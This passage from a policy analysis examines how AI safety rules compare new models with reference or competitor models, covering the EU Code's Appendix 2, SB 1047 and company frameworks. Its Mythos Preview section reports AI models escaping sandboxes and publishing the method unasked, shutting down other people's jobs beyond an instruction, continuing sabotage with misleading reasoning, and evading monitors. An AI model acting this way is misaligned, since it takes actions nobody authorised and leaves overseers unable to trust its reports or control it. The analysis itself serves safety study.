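The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the provision. All three count against chains here. The ordinary meaning of "full" excludes an assessment with parts left out, the surrounding text includes the six-month rule, and the Code says it should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

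On this reading, B and C would each have to be compared directly with A, much as the FDA requires a generic drug to copy the original drug, not another generic. This would keep the small increases that Appendix 2 allows from adding up.

The rule against chains doesn't guarantee that outsiders have tested the reference model. The model may predate the Code, or its provider may have searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The Code also excuses outside evaluation in the second case, and the model probably still counts as fully assessed.

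### How the exception took shape

Three drafts preceded the final Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The third draft contained a forerunner of Appendix 2. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, commented on that draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed a measure for "avoiding duplication of effort for derived models". The final version goes further, because the new model doesn't have to derive from the reference model.

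LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the third draft had narrowed third-party evaluations and given providers more freedom in how they met the Code's aims. Some in the industry wanted the requirements loosened further. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the provider lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

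The drafters kept outside evaluation as the default. Two of the three proposed conditions have counterparts in the final text, which exempts a provider if its model adds no material risk compared with a reference model or if it can't find evaluators. In-house expertise is not grounds for an exemption. The final text also replaced the submission's broad baseline of "existing" models with a single reference model that the provider knows well. Under the industry proposal, a provider could have used the most dangerous model on the market as its baseline. Under Appendix 2, it can do so only if it has detailed knowledge of that model and no reason to think the model's risk is unacceptable.

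### California's limited duty exemption

California's legislature considered a similar idea in 2024. Early versions of Senate Bill 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of very large models, mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These versions offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

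One way for a new model to qualify was to perform worse than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had the exemption. A developer could claim the exemption before training began, using predicted scores for the new model.

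The bill therefore allowed the chains that the EU's wording seems to exclude. These chains would have been less dangerous than chains under Appendix 2. Each model had to score lower than its reference, so measured capability could only fall along the chain, though risks that the benchmarks didn't measure could still have grown. Legislators removed the exemption from later versions, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

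California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, has no exemption based on a reference model. Its definition of catastrophic risk does exclude information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Because that baseline leaves out AI, a developer can't use it to excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same one.

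The AI Act itself defines systemic risk by comparison, tying the term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading, a model could drop out of the category when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations limits this effect as long as the Commission does not change it.

### Use and enforcement so far

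No provider is publicly known to have used Appendix 2. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work follows the Code. METR's template includes a clause any company could adopt. But a provider whose model qualifies may not have to publish a summary of its report, so providers could be using the exception without outsiders knowing.

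The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date. A team of that size could examine a few doubtful comparisons closely but would struggle to repeat the testing behind every one.

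The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

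None of these steps is known to have tested a claim under Appendix 2, but the questions about incidents could lead to such a test. If either company has relied on a model involved in an incident as a safe reference, the Commission could ask whether the company still has grounds to do so. If the company doesn't, the six-month rule will apply.

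## Company rules that compare a model with competitors' models

Some AI companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor's comparable model is unsafe. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use another. This is almost the opposite of the EU's Code, under which a provider can use a competitor's model as a reference only if it knows that model well and has no reason to think it unsafe.

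In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication, but only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause covers the case where another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on three conditions:

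1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk", and that the changes split safety experts.

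The third condition restrains OpenAI very little if the competitor is careless enough. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model for help with an attack. The competitor's filters let half of these requests through, and OpenAI's let 2 percent through. If everyone knows about the competitor's model and can switch to it, 500 people get help whatever OpenAI does. But suppose 600 of them know only OpenAI's model and the rest use the competitor's. With OpenAI's strict filters, 212 people get help, 200 from the competitor and 12 from OpenAI. If OpenAI relaxes its filters to let 40 percent through, the total rises to 440. OpenAI would still be more protective than the competitor, although the number of people getting help would have more than doubled.

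The first condition would rule out that change if OpenAI noticed the 600. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and the framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

The framework's wording is also broader than OpenAI's public summary, which mentions only a competitor that *releases* a high-risk system. An attacker can't use a model that a competitor has developed but not released unless they steal it, so such a model is a poor reason to relax filters against misuse.

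Competitors' models can affect a release decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and from public evidence about their safeguards. The clause's three conditions don't apply to this step, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

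OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the summer of 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Its August 18 announcement covers monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, but doesn't mention the competitor clause. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it placed Astra at that level during the rewrite. OpenAI uses the separate Frontier Governance Framework together with the older document.

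### Four other companies

The other four companies' wording, as Williams and colleagues recorded it in October 2025, is less explicit.

| Company and date of document | Comparison with other models | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the model's capabilities differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security | The recommended level of protection against theft |
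| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophic scenario would occur without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | What the model adds to available tools, including open-weights models | The model's risk level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | What the model adds to public research and "existing tools", which may include other models | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

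OpenAI's clause applies after a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, and it requires a public announcement. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build the comparison into the risk rating. Under their rules, a company could apply weaker safeguards to a model because similar models exist, without having to say that it had relaxed them.

As Meta's test is worded, if Meta and a competitor each have a model that could guide the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen without it, using the other model. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and a sensible evaluator might avoid this odd result.

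Google DeepMind's clause is narrower and easier to defend, because guarding a model heavily achieves little if a thief can easily get an equivalent elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the EU Code's exception for protection against theft. In its February 2025 version, the company also said that its adoption of the safety protocols in general might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025.

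### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a situation where AI would help. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

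The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set a much lower bar for loosening its safeguards. Anthropic might lower them if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception was for cases where Anthropic's AI was needed to prevent a disaster, whereas the 2024 exception was justified by Anthropic's own contribution to the danger being small.

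This clause was in a footnote until February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but those results alone couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards the policy required at higher levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND calls its own top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

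Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time, because the weaker requirement now stays in place instead of the stricter one.

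The new policy is firmer than the old one, though, on the safeguards Anthropic already has. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what other companies do, whereas the footnote in the old policy would have let it lower them. The demanding measures planned for later models, such as security against theft by states, became conditional. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

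Version 3.4, from July 2026, defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower in light of those that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, its periodic Risk Report has to cover four more subjects:

- how its current and future models compare with competitors' in capabilities and safeguards
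- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits there are, if any, in keeping its models available or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. If the argument plays a smaller role, the report needs the extra analysis but not the extra approval. Anthropic decides how large its role was.

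Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk doesn't depend on any of this. Every Risk Report must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards, so readers should be able to see both the total and Anthropic's share of it. This is an advantage over a clause that only requires a company to announce a change in its safeguards. Williams and Freund caution that the system still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. An outside review is mandatory only if a report covers "highly capable" models and omits information an outsider would need to judge its conclusions, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

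An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. For these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose help with AI research coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary while the lead lasts |
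| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as long as necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments don't cover the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one careless competitor. If nine of ten competitors could make a strong case that their models were safe and the tenth couldn't, the second commitment wouldn't apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves it free not to pause.

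### Three judgements about a competitor

Any company that relaxes its safeguards on these grounds has to make three difficult judgements, according to Williams and colleagues.

A company applying such a rule must first decide whether the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Companies find this hard even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable. Joint testing would help, and some companies have collaborated on evaluations.

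Next, the company must establish that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't identify all of them from a model's answers. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a competitor's reliably.

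Finally, the company must judge that relaxing its safeguards would increase total risk only slightly, which requires deciding how large an increase counts as slight.

If a company had an 80 percent chance of getting each judgement right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors would probably also lean towards relaxing its own safeguards. Strong safeguards cost money and slow down releases, so a company under commercial pressure has a motive to overrate its competitor's capabilities and underrate the competitor's safeguards.

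### When total risk stays the same

Even with perfect information about the competitor, a company couldn't be sure of the third judgement, that total risk stays the same. For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. For accidents, the argument fails because people harmed by one company's product are usually additional to those harmed by another's.

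Williams and colleagues mention chatbots that worsen users' mental health or help with suicide. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A careful company has 50 million users and harms them at a tenth of that rate, or 50 people a year. If the careful company adopts the careless one's standard, it will harm 500 people a year, and the total will rise from 150 to 600. The careless company's product was already available, but that did not put the careful company's users at risk.

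Loss of control is worse still. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent

or almost double the risk from one model. Now suppose the second company's safeguards had kept its model's risk at 0.01 percent. The total was then about 1.01 percent, nearly all of it due to the first company. By relaxing its safeguards to the first company's level, the second company would go from contributing about a hundredth of the risk to contributing half.

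Later models add almost as much risk as the first. With nine such models the chance of a disaster is 8.65 percent, and with ten it is 9.56 percent, so the tenth adds 0.91 percentage points, compared with 1 for the first. But that increase is only about 11 percent of the existing risk, so the tenth model would fall within a margin of 20 percent of the baseline.

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. In the case most favourable to the clause, the second model would add no risk, because both models would have the same hidden flaw, the same event would trigger it in both, and two escapes would be no worse than one. Some overlap is plausible because companies use similar training methods. The total risk could also be higher than the formula implies, because escaped models might exchange code and strategies or accidentally make each other more dangerous.

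OpenAI's clause applies in the same way to all three categories that its framework tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The case for relaxing requirements is much weaker for self-improvement, insofar as the danger comes from the model itself and not from attackers looking for the most helpful tool.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends its policy on the grounds that the world's risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company falls behind and eventually can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence how others behave, so its pause may leave the world less safe than before.

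This is a serious argument. In the accident example, if the careful company shut down and all its users moved to the careless one, 600 people a year would be harmed instead of 150, the same increase as if the careful company had stayed open but abandoned its safeguards.

Frontier companies can also influence others. Anthropic says that within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and that some companies later built filters like its own against biological weapons. It also believes that such policies helped shape the laws of California, New York and the EU. Some measures may be beyond any single company. The strongest security, for example, probably requires help from national intelligence agencies.

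There's also a case for admitting all this. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to take very expensive measures or pause. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on the footnote to escape it, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They criticized version 3.0 at first, but concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that nobody will keep.

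But the argument supports staying in the race much better than it supports relaxing safeguards. Suppose a careless company's model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful company's has a 0.1 percent chance. By staying, the careful company adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so its research and example have to lower the careless company's risk by more than that to reduce the total. That's easy to imagine. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 0.5 percent, it has to cut the careless company's risk by about half. At 1 percent, even eliminating the careless company's risk would only offset its own.

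The evidence that Anthropic influences other companies has the same limitation, because those companies copied its strict policy. If they copy the conditional one, some may weaken their commitments without adopting the Risk Reports that come with it. Williams and Freund list this possibility among their concerns.

Another objection is that the clauses let the least careful company set everyone's standard. One company with a powerful model and weak safeguards could give every competitor with such a clause grounds to relax its own safeguards at once. OpenAI tries to prevent this by staying above that company's level, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on it. Anthropic's definition treats the risks from other AI systems as unavoidable. That's reasonable for a model whose weights anyone can already download, but much less reasonable for models from companies with their own clauses, because what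 those companies do next depends partly on what Anthropic does. Standards could also fall gradually, as each company adds a little risk that looks acceptable on its own.

Responsibility doesn't disappear when others are also at fault, either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. If that were a defence, nobody would be responsible. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold every operator liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI company that identified a risk and guarded against it, then weakened its safeguards because a competitor had, might also find it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

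They also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The aviation comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because attackers blocked by one model may well look for another.

If the problem is collective, the obvious remedy is regulation that binds every developer. Anthropic agrees in principle, and recommends in its policy that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic seems to be doing less to obtain it than its own argument calls for. They add that a company that paused would send a credible signal of danger and might prompt others to act, and that a company won't have the same effect if it reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies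 a release.

Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping some safeguards than others. Anthropic says it introduced its current biological protections alone and at reasonable cost. Careful companies may also gain customers and staff, and have less to change when regulation arrives. The collective-action argument, that a safeguard does little good unless competitors adopt it too, is most convincing for security against theft by states, which is extremely expensive and achieves little if a state can steal an equivalent model elsewhere. It is least convincing for preventing loss of control, because each company's safeguards reduce the danger from its own model whatever the others do.

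### Decisions made without the clauses

Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company relaxing its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI's release of Astra would have been an obvious occasion, because the model had reached the framework's highest level and its safeguards had delayed parts of its development. OpenAI instead defended the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. When it released gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with other open models, which is closer to the clause's reasoning. But it had concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High capability, so there was no requirement to relax.

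By its own account, Anthropic never needed its old footnote either. Version 3.4 describes a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and says this "has not yet arisen".

A company that wants lighter requirements can also change its policy. In May 2025, eight days before activating stronger protections for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It justified the change by the kinds of attack it expected, not by what competitors were doing. Its justification for version 3.0 of the policy did rely on competitors, and that version changed far more than a single use of the footnote would have. The footnote would have applied only if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas Anthropic rewrote the policy for a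 situation that it only thought likely enough to prepare for.

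## Models that can do what earlier models could not

Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding security flaws in the Firefox browser but bad at exploiting them, turning them into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model produced 181 working attacks. The benchmark had 250 trials and left out some of the browser's normal defences.

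If nobody ever used Opus 4.6 to attack Firefox users, that would be almost no evidence that Mythos Preview was safe to release, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have carried out such an attack regardless of its safeguards.

### Clean records that come from inability

An attacker can succeed with a model's help only if the request gets past the safeguards and the model is able to do the task. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working attack. The old model can't write one, and the new model succeeds 70 percent of the time.

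| Requests the safeguards block | Successes with the old model | Successes with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 |
| 90 percent | 0 | 70 |
| 99 percent | 0 | 7 |

The old model has the same record of harm in every row, so a developer who looks only at that record can't tell which row applies. The developer finds out after releasing the new model, when the number of attacks could be 7 or 700, depending on the row.

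The developer could instead count how many requests the old model's safeguards blocked. That is better evidence, but it probably overstates how well the safeguards would work on the new model, because few people work hard to get past the filters of a model that can't give them what they want. More people will try once the new model can help them.

The same problem arises when measuring a model's own tendencies. A model that has never broken out of its test environment may be well behaved, or it may not know how to break out. Counting attempts as well as successes helps distinguish the two. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and successful ones in about 0.01 percent. If only successes were counted, a less skilled model that tried just as often but always failed would look the same as one that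 never tried. But attempts also depend on ability, because a model has to see a possible way out before it can try it.

### Fewer failures and more damage

Even when both models can misbehave, comparing how often they do so can give the wrong answer about which is safer. Expected damage is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average damage per failure. If a new model failed half as often as the old one on the same number of tasks, it would still cause more expected damage if its average failure were more than twice as damaging.

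| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures per year | 100 | 50 |
| Average damage per failure | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The new model does two and a half times as much damage as the old one. If people also trust it with three times as much work, the total rises to $750,000. Halving the failure rate lowers the risk only if damage per failure times the amount of use grows by less than a factor of two.

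Average damage is also much harder to measure than the failure rate. An average of $5,000 could mean that 49 of the 50 failures cost $1,000 each and the other costs $201,000. The whole increase in risk then comes from one failure in a million tasks, and a developer who tests the model on 10,000 tasks has about a 99 percent chance of missing it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model was the best-aligned it had released by essentially every measure it had, meaning that the model's behaviour came closest to what Anthropic intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The system card compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and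 follow them to more dangerous places.

Mythos Preview brought a large jump in ability, though its exact size is uncertain. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single index, which rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast with Mythos Preview as before, depending on the point chosen as the end of the earlier trend. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new score precisely. In outside tests, Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed in a simulated industrial control system and found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox.

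The model's average behaviour improved. In Anthropic's tests, deception and successful misuse fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. In a simulated production system with many opportunities to cut corners, the model took destructive actions 0.3 percent of the time, less often than any earlier Claude model tested.

The rare failures were worse. A simulated user told an early version to escape a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When told to stop one evaluation job, another early version shut down all similar jobs for everyone at the company. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving versions that predated its most effective training changes.

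One outside test found that Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 in a way that average scores would have hidden. Testers placed the models partway through a research task where the assistant had already begun sabotaging the work. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. In 65 percent of the cases where it continued, its written reasoning didn't match what it did, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates shows that the early version continued the sabotage while giving misleading reasoning in about 7.8 percent of all cases, compared with 0.15 percent for Opus 4.6, or roughly 50 times as often. A later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases. The set-up was artificial, because a model in real use would first have to start the sabotage itself.

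Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably get a higher rating, so present safeguards would not keep the risk low.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners, who could use it only for cyber defence. It did this mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. Limiting access is sensible when evidence from earlier models no longer applies, because it reduces exposure while the developer collects evidence about the new one. The restriction did little to reduce risks inside Anthropic, where staff were already using the model widely. Anthropic had kept the first version out of its internal coding tools during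 a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, but the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once the model was in use.

### What earlier models can show about a new one

Part of Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview was its experience with earlier models. The argument, as Anthropic sets it out, has five steps:

1. Earlier models couldn't reliably hide a consistent harmful goal across an enormous number of conversations.
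2. If one of them had had such a goal, somebody would therefore have seen signs of it.
3. Nobody did.
4. Anthropic's way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so it probably lacks them too.

An earlier model's clean record is more informative if the model could not conceal a bad goal, because any such goal would have shown up in the record. If the model could not act on a bad goal, its record would be clean whether or not it had one.

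The argument's weak point is its fifth step, which assumes that greater ability didn't change what the training produced. Anthropic gave the argument less weight than in earlier assessments because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was bigger than the jumps between previous releases. It also allows for two exceptions: a model whose training data somebody has deliberately corrupted, and a model that avoids misbehaving because it can't risk getting caught. It considers the second very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, which lacked the skill to keep up such a strategy. Mythos Preview was slightly more skilled. In one test of secret side tasks, it went undetected in about 3.8 percent of the transcripts with long written reasoning, up from about zero.

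A run of good models is also limited evidence that the next one will be good. Suppose a developer has released ten models without harmful goals and started with no opinion about how often its training goes wrong. If each model is an independent draw from the same process, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will have harmful goals. Claude models aren't independent, because Anthropic trains each one partly on transcripts from its predecessors. This makes the next model more likely to resemble them, including in any flaw that nobody has found.

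The February 2026 Risk Report used the same argument, and Anthropic used it again in August. It was the first of four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that Mythos 5, or an unreleased internal model, Model 2, had severe misalignment that appeared across a wide range of situations and went undetected. The report also lists a limitation, which is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

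In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but worries that part of the argument from earlier models gets too much weight, and doubts that Anthropic would notice the warning signs it relies on. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is a good objection to the second and third steps, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is strong evidence only if someone was looking for it. A persistent goal that appeared everywhere would still be much harder to miss than three incidents. Mowshowitz adds that misbehaviour might appear only when the model is confident that it isn't being tested.

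The size of a jump can also be hard to judge, because a model can gain little on a capability index and still improve a lot in a particular ability. Anthropic said Model 2 was not a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index. But Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, in a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

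Outsiders have had little chance to check the record of the earlier models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument using only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

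In June Anthropic called the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low". In August it raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults, so a reader could have predicted how the new models would tend to behave, but would have had no past case of a Claude model breaking into a company from which to judge how much damage that behaviour could do.

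### The hybrid argument

A developer doesn't have to throw away all its earlier evidence because a model has gained one new ability. It can reuse the evidence that still applies and test the rest directly:

1. Choose an earlier model whose risks somebody has examined directly, and write down the conditions on which that evidence depends.
2. List everything that has changed, including the model's abilities and tendencies, the tools and permissions it has, who uses it and how closely they check its work.
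3. Go through the ways in which harm could come about, and ask whether any change on the list affects each one.
4. Where nothing relevant has changed, carry the earlier evidence over.
5. Where something has, get direct evidence about the new model.
6. Add the inherited and newly measured risks together and compare the total with the acceptable limit.

In symbols, the developer has to show that

Σ R(old, unchanged hazards) + Σ R(new, changed hazards) ≤ L

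so it still needs L, and it needs an absolute demonstration for every changed hazard. What it saves is the work of repeating the others. The third step resembles the EU Code's test for "materially different" ways of causing harm, and the rule that a medical device can't rely on a predicate if its technology raises a different question of safety.

Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report for Claude Opus 4 ended with conditions that a later model would have to meet for the report to cover it. The report left out most of what the company had learned from Opus 4 after release, since a new model would have no such record. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Stating the conditions makes it harder to apply old evidence to a new model that it doesn't fit.

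Under its current policy, Anthropic must explain how a "significantly more capable" model changes the analysis in its last Risk Report. For Mythos Preview, the result was a division much like the one above:

| Risk | How Anthropic treated it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | More capable, but similar enough for the earlier analysis to hold, with equal or stronger protections |
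| Novel chemical and biological weapons | New expert tests and trials, with an overall picture similar to the last report's |
| Misalignment | A separate 60-page assessment |
| Automated research | Earlier conclusion kept, but with less confidence than for any previous model |

Developers can't list changes they don't know about. While assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the software that scores the model in training access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to make it look good, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so some of the older evidence was less reliable than it had seemed at the time.

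### Changes that interact

The division also assumes that the developer can judge the changes one at a time. Suppose a model tries to evade its monitoring in 1 percent of long tasks and succeeds in 1 percent of those attempts, so it evades monitoring in 0.01 percent of tasks. One change makes it try five times as often, which alone raises the figure to 0.05 percent. Another makes each attempt 20 times as likely to succeed, which alone raises it to 0.2 percent. Adding both increases to the original figure gives 0.24 percent, well below a limit of 0.5 percent. But the attempt rate and the success rate multiply, so with both changes the model evades monitoring in 20 percent of 5 percent of tasks, or 1 percent.

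Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. A developer can instead test the finished model with all the changes included, but that means assessing the whole model again, which the hybrid argument was supposed to avoid.

A safeguard can also become less effective without being changed. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the sandboxes or automatic blocks used for its most autonomous work, because the model had already bypassed earlier versions of these safeguards to do harmless things. A list of changes to the safeguards would omit a sandbox that hadn't been altered. Because Mythos Preview behaved better than earlier models, staff also came to trust it with more access and checked on it less often.

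### The Boeing 737 MAX

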